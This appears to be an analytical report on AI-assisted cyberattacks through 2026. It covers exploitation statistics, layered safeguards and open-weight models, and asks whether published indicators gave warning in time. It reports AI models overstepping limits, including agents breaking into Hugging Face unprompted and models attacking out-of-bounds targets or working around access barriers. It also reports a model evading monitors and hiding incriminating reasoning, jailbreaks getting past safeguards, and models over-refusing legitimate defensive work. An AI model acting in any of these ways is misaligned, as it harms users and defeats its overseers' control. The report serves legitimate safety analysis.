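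Across the three cases, the number of victims rose from a few to hundreds within a year, mostly because the attackers had different aims. Spies choose a small number of valuable targets, which are often well defended, while the print-server attacker went after anyone who ran the vulnerable PaperCut software. Nearly half of that attacker's victims were in education, probably because schools and universities are among PaperCut's main customers.

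Before this campaign, attackers had also exploited single flaws across many organisations within days. Chinese groups were exploiting React2Shell two days after its publication, and people attacked PaperCut before AI could have helped them much. This campaign was new in that a single attacker could hand most of the labour to an open-weight model. GreyNoise has no case of the same attacker working without AI to compare it with, so nobody can say how much longer the campaign would have taken without the model.

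### Steady rates and severe cases

The print-server campaign exploited two flaws, so it adds at most two entries to a list that gained 495 in half a year. It would also raise Garrity's count of flaws exploited within a month by at most two. His statistics could stay flat through many campaigns of this size if each exploited only a few flaws.

Other AI-assisted attacks don't appear in those statistics because they don't depend on a software flaw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, and mostly got in by tricking people into granting access to their accounts. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters relied mainly on stolen login details. Anthropic argues that AI adds less risk by producing exploits than by making every stage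 of an attack faster and cheaper. If that is right, counts of exploited flaws would miss much of AI's effect.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were the most notable, and that they aren't typical. In a separate analysis, it examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, including only those with enough detail to assess. Nobody has published how many AI-assisted attacks failed, or how many succeeded without anyone noticing the AI. Without those numbers, we can't calculate a rate from the three severe incidents or say how many more to expect next year.

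By mid-2026, AI had very probably not doubled the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month. The figures for early 2025 and early 2026 were steady, but chance alone can move a count of 200 a fair amount, so they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15% to a rise of about 25%. The 2026 count may also grow as late evidence comes in. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which supports the same conclusion for that earlier period.

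That limit applies to a period when the strongest models were mostly available only to their developers and selected partners. The models that matter most for ordinary criminals are the ones anyone can download. One of these, GLM 5.3, built the Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's experiment. It came out in August, but VulnCheck's data end in June, so they cannot show what attackers have done with it.

Attackers' choices also keep the rates low, regardless of ability. Somebody who can already break into hundreds of organisations through one flaw has little reason to exploit fifty more. Arguing that a model can't exploit flaws requires evidence that it would fail if somebody tried, and flaws that nobody tried to exploit don't provide any. That argument no longer works for the DeepSeek model used against the print servers, at least for recently patched flaws in similar software.

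## Which safeguards replace inability, and how well do they work?

As models become more capable of helping with cyberattacks, developers rely on four main safeguards: training models to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts for misuse, and limiting the most advanced capabilities to approved users. In published tests, the newest closed models refuse nearly every plain request for an exploit. The safeguards work less well against experts, and they also block many people who are trying to protect their own systems. Most of the safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model, and by mid-2026 downloadable models were only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

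### The layers

| Layer | How it works | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the model, but users can often undo it easily |
| Classifiers | Separate systems check for misuse and block it | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The developer looks for misuse across conversations, then restricts or bans the account | Lost |
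| Tiered access | Only vetted users get the most advanced abilities | Lost |

Developers stack these layers because each catches some of what the others miss. If a model refuses 91.5% of malicious requests and a classifier catches 95% of the rest (the second number is invented), about 0.4% get through both. The true figure would be higher if requests that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier.

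### How well models refuse malicious users

GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests is 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Astra's system card, the tests use a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, which were instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were therefore bound to score badly. Half of the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. The tests cover the model without the classifiers around it.

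Such tests can establish that one model resists a known set of attacks better than another, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten attempts would get at least one harmful answer from Sol 99.5% of the time and from Astra 59% of the time. Astra's nearly fivefold advantage on a single attempt would shrink to less than twofold. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in a second set of tests, where attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt.

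How well the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, worked depended on who was trying to get past them. OpenAI's default filters stopped all of the model's ExploitGym successes when nobody made a special effort to evade them. But AISI's expert testers found a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These results cover a casual user and a skilled team with time to spare, so neither measures how often the safeguards would fail against an ordinary criminal.

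A small safeguard failure rate also matters more once the model can carry out attacks, because the chance of harm is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. With its cyber safeguards disabled, Astra captured the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every completed run. On tasks like that, the rate of harm is nearly equal to the rate at which the model complies.

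### Staying within bounds

A model that refuses to help criminals can still overstep while working for an honest user. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went after an out-of-bounds target, a hidden second copy of the answer, 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Reaching that copy required a real attack, about as difficult as one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face break-in and didn't train Astra on copies of it, although it does penalise cheating on other tasks during training. The result is some evidence that Astra has learned general restraint. But the test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The test could also miss rare attempts, since finding none in 500 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of 0.6%.

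OpenAI's other tests support that warning. One checked whether the model would respect a barrier it met while working, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the controls that would probably stop many of the workarounds. Still, a developer who had seen only the first test might have concluded that the problem was solved.

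OpenAI runs a monitor whenever Astra uses tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI saw this mainly in tests that instructed the model to hide, so the results don't show that Astra evades monitoring in ordinary use.

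### What the safeguards cost defenders

Defenders ask about the same things as attackers and probably far outnumber them. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 5% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. These numbers are invented, but any filter for something rare has this problem.

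*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests, using 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, if answers too vague to use count as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. It was highest for some of the most useful work, at 43.8% for making a system's settings more secure and 34.3% for analysing malicious software.

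Those words can't explain most of the refusals, though. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained one, and that those requests accounted for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that the overall meaning of a request predicted refusal far better than its keywords did. The models seem to have refused requests that generally resembled harmful ones, and defenders can't avoid that resemblance by choosing different words.

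Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't make them more likely to comply. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may mention it mainly when a request sounds dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and asked again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, but they seem to have retried only the refused requests, in which case the rate could only fall. The models they tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) date from 2024, and developers have since made their safeguards much stricter.

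The newest evidence on those stricter safeguards comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models three requests about each of 430 vulnerable programs: explain the flaw, write a demonstration that triggers it, and write a working exploit. It counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Three security experts rated the demonstrations from 1 to 4, based on how much work would remain before an attacker could use the result. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones in total.

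| Model | Safe requests answered | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% |

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. They did this by declining all requests for demonstrations and exploits, however harmless. Opus 5.5 must also have declined nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw, which is routine work for software maintainers.

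Saebo and colleagues combine the two rates by adding the share of safe requests answered to the share of risky ones refused, then subtracting one. A perfect model scores 1. A mechanical rule that answers every request for an explanation and refuses everything else scores 0.733, even though it ignores how dangerous each demonstration is. None of the ten models scored higher than this rule. Astra came closest, with 0.724.

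Some of the apparent error may come from the labels, since pairs of experts agreed on whether a demonstration crossed the risk threshold only 82% of the time. But changing the labels would not make the five strict models better at distinguishing high-risk demonstrations from low-risk ones, because they treated all demonstrations alike.

Filters outside the closed models produced 99.5% of the refusals. Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases, so the test is weak evidence of what the model would have done if the request had reached it. In a few cases, filters on two older models triggered only after the model had produced something that worked. A benchmark may still count these late refusals, even though they don't necessarily prevent harm.

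Wrongful refusals can also push defenders towards models with fewer safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face found that the leading closed models would not help with critical parts of its defence. It used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Judging the content of a request

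Stated purpose is a poor guide to whether a request is safe, since attackers can lie about it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction and complied when the same request had a different one. They propose that developers ignore the stated purpose and rate what the model would actually do, on five scales:

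- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could cause
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much it would improve somebody's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for it

The framework's examples show how a request can change along the first scale. Scanning a private program for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those weaknesses contributes a meaningful part, and finding targets and using the exploits on them contributes nearly all of it. A developer could allow the first request, refuse the third, and decide on the second by weighing the other scales. The framework doesn't specify which requests to allow. A cautious developer might allow only those with low potential harm and at least moderate defensive value. But Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the proposal, says this policy would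 probably block many useful defensive requests.

Saebo and colleagues' results suggest that content can reveal risk. When they gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash demonstrations from the highest of their four levels, the number of flaws it could exploit rose from 15 to 26 out of 27. Demonstrations from the next level down raised the number only from 14 to 17 out of 24. A policy that allowed low-level demonstrations and refused high-level ones would therefore help defenders more than today's blanket refusals do, while adding fairly little risk.

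Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests by hand, but a working system would need to rate them automatically, and even experts sometimes disagree on the ratings. The framework is also applied to one request at a time, so it can miss an attacker who spreads the work over many small requests. Catching such an attacker requires monitoring across conversations.

A safeguard that looks only at the content of a request can't always distinguish a defender testing a network from a criminal attacking one, because both may need exactly the same help. Tiered access also checks who is asking. Linder and colleagues suggest levels of verification, from simple registration to full identity checks, with more help at each level. OpenAI has begun to do something similar with Astra. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber skills, and it plans wider access for defenders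 through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Tiered access works only if the checks keep attackers out and approved users protect their accounts. A small charity or school that can't easily get approved is left with the restricted version.

### Why open-weight models are different

All of this assumes the developer controls the model. After an open-weight release, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, improve its filters for everyone or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the model, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people with the parameters can often reverse it easily.

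Recent open-weight models have little refusal training to reverse. GLM 5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests in CyberDualEval, and the other two open-weight models refused 15 in total. Each of the three succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests that Saebo and colleagues could check. Z.ai, which developed GLM 5.3, had delayed releasing the model's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Those controls evidently did not cover requests like the ones in CyberDualEval.

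The tendency to overstep is also harder to contain in a model that anyone can run. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 violated instructions and succeeded at multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. OpenAI can monitor every copy of Astra that its customers use, but Z.ai can't monitor copies of GLM 5.3 on other people's machines.

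### How far behind they are

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models had the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. To measure the lag, AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the closest score, and counted the months between their release dates.

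The lower figure, four months, comes from 70 short exercises with five attempts at each. On these, GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. The higher figure comes from the simulated network The Last Ones, where GLM 5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately judged GLM 5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports the four-month figure.

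Open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but DeepSeek didn't get as far into the network, so the extra runs wouldn't necessarily make up the difference. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, and actual costs may differ.

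In later tests, how far open-weight models lag depends on what is measured. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the same pattern. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, only months after the first closed models, but it solved none of the hardest research tasks. Open-weight models seem to reach a first success quickly but take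 longer to become reliable.

GLM 5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare it to Mythos Preview because it can build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and had predicted that such skills would spread. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM 5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's combined scale. That would be January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. The two findings are compatible if GLM 5.3 can do the same kinds of tasks as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

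### The clock

When a closed model reaches a dangerous level of skill, its developer's safeguards protect the public only until an open-weight model matches it. AISI calls this interval "a preparation time" for defenders. One such interval may already have ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, in February 2026. Four months later, anyone could download GLM 5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short exercises. OpenAI's safeguards still worked, but an attacker who needed only that level of skill could use GLM 5.2 instead of trying to get past them.

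OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. By the same arithmetic, an open-weight equivalent would arrive roughly between January and April 2027 with a lag of four to seven months, or between March and July with the older lag of six to ten months. Defenders can't spend that whole period looking for the flaws such a model could exploit, because suppliers also need time to fix them and users need time to install the patches.

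AISI did not make this projection, and it cautions that the lag may change. Its measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, so they don't show whether open-weight developers can repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month. A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in skill. If closed models double the length of task they can complete every eight months, open-weight models eight months behind can complete tasks half as long. They would still be at half if the doubling time and the lag both fell to four months.

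Release decisions can also affect when models willing to help with cyberattacks become able to succeed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. If Z.ai and its rivals kept their strongest models closed, the lag would grow even if their skills kept pace, though a single developer releasing its strongest model would be enough to end it.

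## Would the published indicators have given warning in time?

Published capability tests gave about five months' warning of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen since September 2026, but almost no warning of the jump in ability in April. Exploitation statistics gave no useful warning of either. Experts and government agencies mostly predicted the direction correctly, but several expected slower progress.

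### The record by date

The table covers only what an outsider could have known in each month.

| Date | Capability tests | Real attacks | Developers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | GPT-4o cooperates in 97% of replies but fails all five rewritten exercises | Mandiant's average time-to-exploit is 5 days (for 2023) | OpenAI still cites its models' limitations as a reason for confidence |
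| November 2025 | Peters's estimate from June: a six-minute time horizon, doubling every five months | Anthropic discloses a spying campaign run largely by Claude, with about 30 targets and few successes | OpenAI has not yet treated any model as High for cyber |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has scored 76% on a capture-the-flag test, up from 27% for GPT-5 | VulnCheck: attackers exploited 28.9% of the flaws it added in 2025 on or before publication | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, without definitive evidence |
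| April 2026 | Mythos Preview builds 181 Firefox exploits, while Opus 4.6 built two | Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, and it does not blame AI | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public |
| July 2026 | AISI finds open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones | AI agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says they were its own | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates High |
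| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench | VulnCheck's data to June show no rise in flaws exploited within a month | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and releases it two days later |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra captures Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | The NCSC has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks | OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical too |

An indicator is leading if it changes before the event it should warn of, coincident if it changes at about the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. In the next table, the event is a model becoming able to carry out real attacks, so that its developer can no longer count on those attacks failing.

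| Indicator | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in task length, and partial progress on hard tests | Leading | Both rise while models still fail at complete attacks |
| Complete success on realistic tests | Coincident | It measures the ability itself |
| Developers' risk ratings | Coincident, sometimes leading | They rest on such tests, but a cautious developer may act before the evidence is definitive |
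| Reports of AI-run attacks | Lagging | Someone has to attack, and investigators have to notice and recognise the AI |
| Time-to-exploit and the ratio of exploited to published flaws | Lagging | Both need recorded attacks, and both can change for reasons unrelated to AI |
| EPSS scores | Lagging | The scoring model learns from past attacks and has no data on what AI models can do |

A leading indicator helps only if people see it in time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated internally that task length was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* covered the estimate in May, two models had already exceeded it. Test results can also come out after a model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, and AISI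 published its results on 1 December.

Whether an indicator is leading or coincident also depends on who needs the warning. A closed model's success is a coincident indicator for its developer but a leading one for defenders, who have until criminals get a similar model to prepare. Mythos Preview's exploits became public in April, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits, came out in August.

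### Did exploitation statistics look calm?

The published indicators mostly did give warning in time in 2026. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of the year, almost the same number as in the two previous years. Over the same months, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee on 4 June that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning that the best models could complete nearly all the tasks.

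In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, British officials were still waiting for a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

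These two statements can both be true, because the earlier one compares exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws, and the later one is about attacks that use AI. But if the rise began in September, the public heard about it more than two months later.

Delays in the statistics explain at most part of the low attack numbers in the first half of 2026. The best models could already carry out attacks, but most criminals had no access to Mythos Preview in the spring, so the numbers may have been roughly accurate. The NCSC attributes the autumn's attacks largely to hacking frameworks, originally built for security testing, that people combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

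Counts of exploited flaws could also miss much of the autumn's rise. The NCSC found that attackers were using familiar weaknesses. One example it gives of what AI can now find in minutes is a forgotten key, which has no CVE number and so wouldn't appear in those counts. The agency also notes that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so attacks with quieter tools could take longer to show up.

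Other exploitation figures, including Mandiant's, would have given warning too early. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) cites a 34% rise in exploitation of vulnerabilities from Verizon's 2025 report, but GPT-4o was still failing teaching exercises at the time.

### Models of the risk

Most safety frameworks trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability, without estimating how much harm would follow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the harm. Their project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack and calculated the expected damage from each in a year:

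damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Fairly small gains in those chances and in the number of attempts can therefore multiply the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, that each attempt has five steps with a 55% chance each, and that each success does $1 million of damage. About 5% of attempts succeed, and the damage is about $50 million. If AI raises the chance at each step to 65% and lets every group make 15 attempts, 11.6% of 1,500 attempts succeed and the damage more than triples, to $174 million.

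To connect the model to AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each factor would change once an AI could solve particular tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, another set of hacking tasks. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, then discussed them and estimated again. This kind of exercise, a Delphi study, takes weeks or months. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the thousands of estimates in the full set of models, instructing it to answer as five different kinds of expert.

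In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. An AI that had mastered both benchmarks would raise it significantly further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the study's details support that advice. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower than it, and another gave the same estimates no matter how hard the task was. Claude's probabilities were close to the experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

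So far, the model's record mostly shows how quickly its inputs became outdated. When Murray and colleagues chose the model's value for the state of the art, the best Cybench score was 55%. Mythos Preview completed the benchmark four months after the report came out, so Cybench can no longer distinguish it from stronger models. The damage estimates are hard to check because nobody keeps reliable records of how much cybercrime AI causes.

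Researchers have proposed ways to speed up this work and base decisions on it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates panels of language models, since a human study records opinion at one point in time and there is rarely money to reconvene the experts. The cheaper panels could keep pace with new models, but if they share the tendency Murray and colleagues found in Claude, they would consistently underestimate the number of attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes identifying dangerous thresholds early with Bayesian networks, the kind of linked probabilities SaferAI also uses. These thresholds would still depend on tests that a new model might solve completely within months.

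### Experts and forecasters

Forecasters did worse on hacking than on general programming in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they expected 88% and the result was 81%. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because some hadn't extended the existing trend and many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny. The mistake about publication matters here because outsiders can use a capability test as a warning only if developers or testers release the results, as they did in 2025.

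Few forecasts of actual attacks have reached their deadline. When one question closed around June 2026, a crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform gave a 4% chance that a seriously disruptive cyberattack would hit critical infrastructure in a G20 country, and no such attack happened. This is weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster who had said 20% would also have been right to think an attack unlikely. The 4% was also the crowd's last forecast, made when almost no time was left for an attack.

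Longer forecasts can't be scored yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even with practical countermeasures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The study gives no separate figure for cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records) consider a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. That survey wasn't specifically about cyber risk either.

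Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Few people know both AI development and offensive security well.

Koch's May 2026 forecast gives dates but no probabilities. Koch expected better phishing and faster use of published security advice within the first six months. After 18 to 36 months, he expected criminal services that package AI agents and a larger number of attackers able to run multi-step campaigns. Yet within four months, one attacker's agents had broken into print servers at 395 organisations, and by November the NCSC was describing ready-made frameworks in use across several sectors. Koch predicted the right developments, but at least some arrived more than a year early.

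### Government assessments

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, combined classified intelligence with industry and academic evidence. The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means roughly 25–35% on the British government's scale, and expected skilled people to stay involved. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. That was arguably the kind of attack the NCSC had considered unlikely, although no criminal or state was behind it. One such event doesn't refute a 25–35% forecast, and the NCSC had also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

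The NCSC also judged it almost certain that AI would further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. It didn't specify how to measure that time, and published figures for 2025 range from −7 to 120 days, so the forecast is hard to score.

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave no probabilities and didn't define the transformation, so no particular outcome would have proved them wrong. The warning was late as a signal of capability, because it came 11 weeks after Mythos Preview. But it came about ten weeks before the rise in attacks, and the agencies included practical advice for organisations, such as patching faster and replacing unsupported systems.

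The NCSC has since made more specific forecasts. In June, it judged that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November, it called it "highly likely" (80–90%) that AI-powered malware would be part of a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Both forecasts have two years to run, but the attacks the NCSC reported three weeks later already resemble those it forecast in June.

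### On trend or a jump?

Meserole argued in June 2026 that the new models "do not represent an unexpected jump". His main evidence was a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which he considered only slightly above the projection. He also pointed to a steady series of security flaws found with AI. An AI agent found a flaw in the database SQLite in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with AI in spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep found about 20 that summer.

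The scores look less smooth if we count failures. Mythos Preview failed 7% of the tasks, roughly half the 13% that the forecast implied and a third of the roughly 20% that earlier leading models failed. SWE-bench Verified measures software repair rather than hacking, and in 2025 forecasters overestimated scores on it while underestimating scores on Cybench. The discoveries came from different teams with different budgets, and finding a flaw doesn't require the skill to exploit it.

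AISI's experience suggests that the indicators would not have given warning in time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends, and models captured Zero Energy much sooner than AISI had expected. Those models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. When AISI published those results on 1 December, the NCSC released a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

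Both sides may be partly right. AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Steady general progress can still produce a sudden rise in success on long tasks. In that case, a forecaster watching general skill could have known that capable models were coming, as Meserole says, but not in which quarter, which a developer needs to know to schedule its safeguards.

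### Acting too early and too late

If developers restrict a model too early, they take a useful tool away from defenders. A British government pilot called Project DROMOS used advanced AI to search government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The NCSC's Paul Chichester described flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. If developers act too late, attackers can keep using a capable, compliant model, and the number of victims grows each month.

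The balance between these errors shifts as models improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer receives 1,000 malicious requests and 99,000 legitimate ones a month. Its safeguards would cut compliance with the malicious requests from 95% to 10%, but would wrongly block 5% of the legitimate ones, or 4,950. If the model succeeds at 1% of the malicious requests it accepts, the safeguards prevent 8.5 harmful results a month, or one for about every 580 wrongful refusals. If it succeeds at 20%, they prevent 170, or one for about every 29 wrongful refusals. A single harmful result could be trivial or could shut down a hospital, but a safeguard that seems excessive for a weak model can be justified for a strong one.

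Giving vetted defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces the drawbacks of acting early. For an open-weight model, the warning has to come before the release, because nobody can add safeguards afterwards.

A warning also has to come early enough for developers to build the safeguards. If that takes six months, they had to start preparing for a model like Mythos Preview in October 2025. Peters's estimate, the main public trend at the time, implied a time horizon of about 24 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so an outsider relying on the published record would have started preparing too late.

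OpenAI had more time before Astra, because it had begun treating its models as High nearly seven months before it rated Astra Critical. The later delays to Astra suggest that an even earlier start would have been useful, though the decision may have looked premature at the time.

Defenders may need more warning than developers do. An attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails, whereas a defender who installs a faulty patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that people therefore have to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon expects reliable automated defences to take time and research, and advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means until then.
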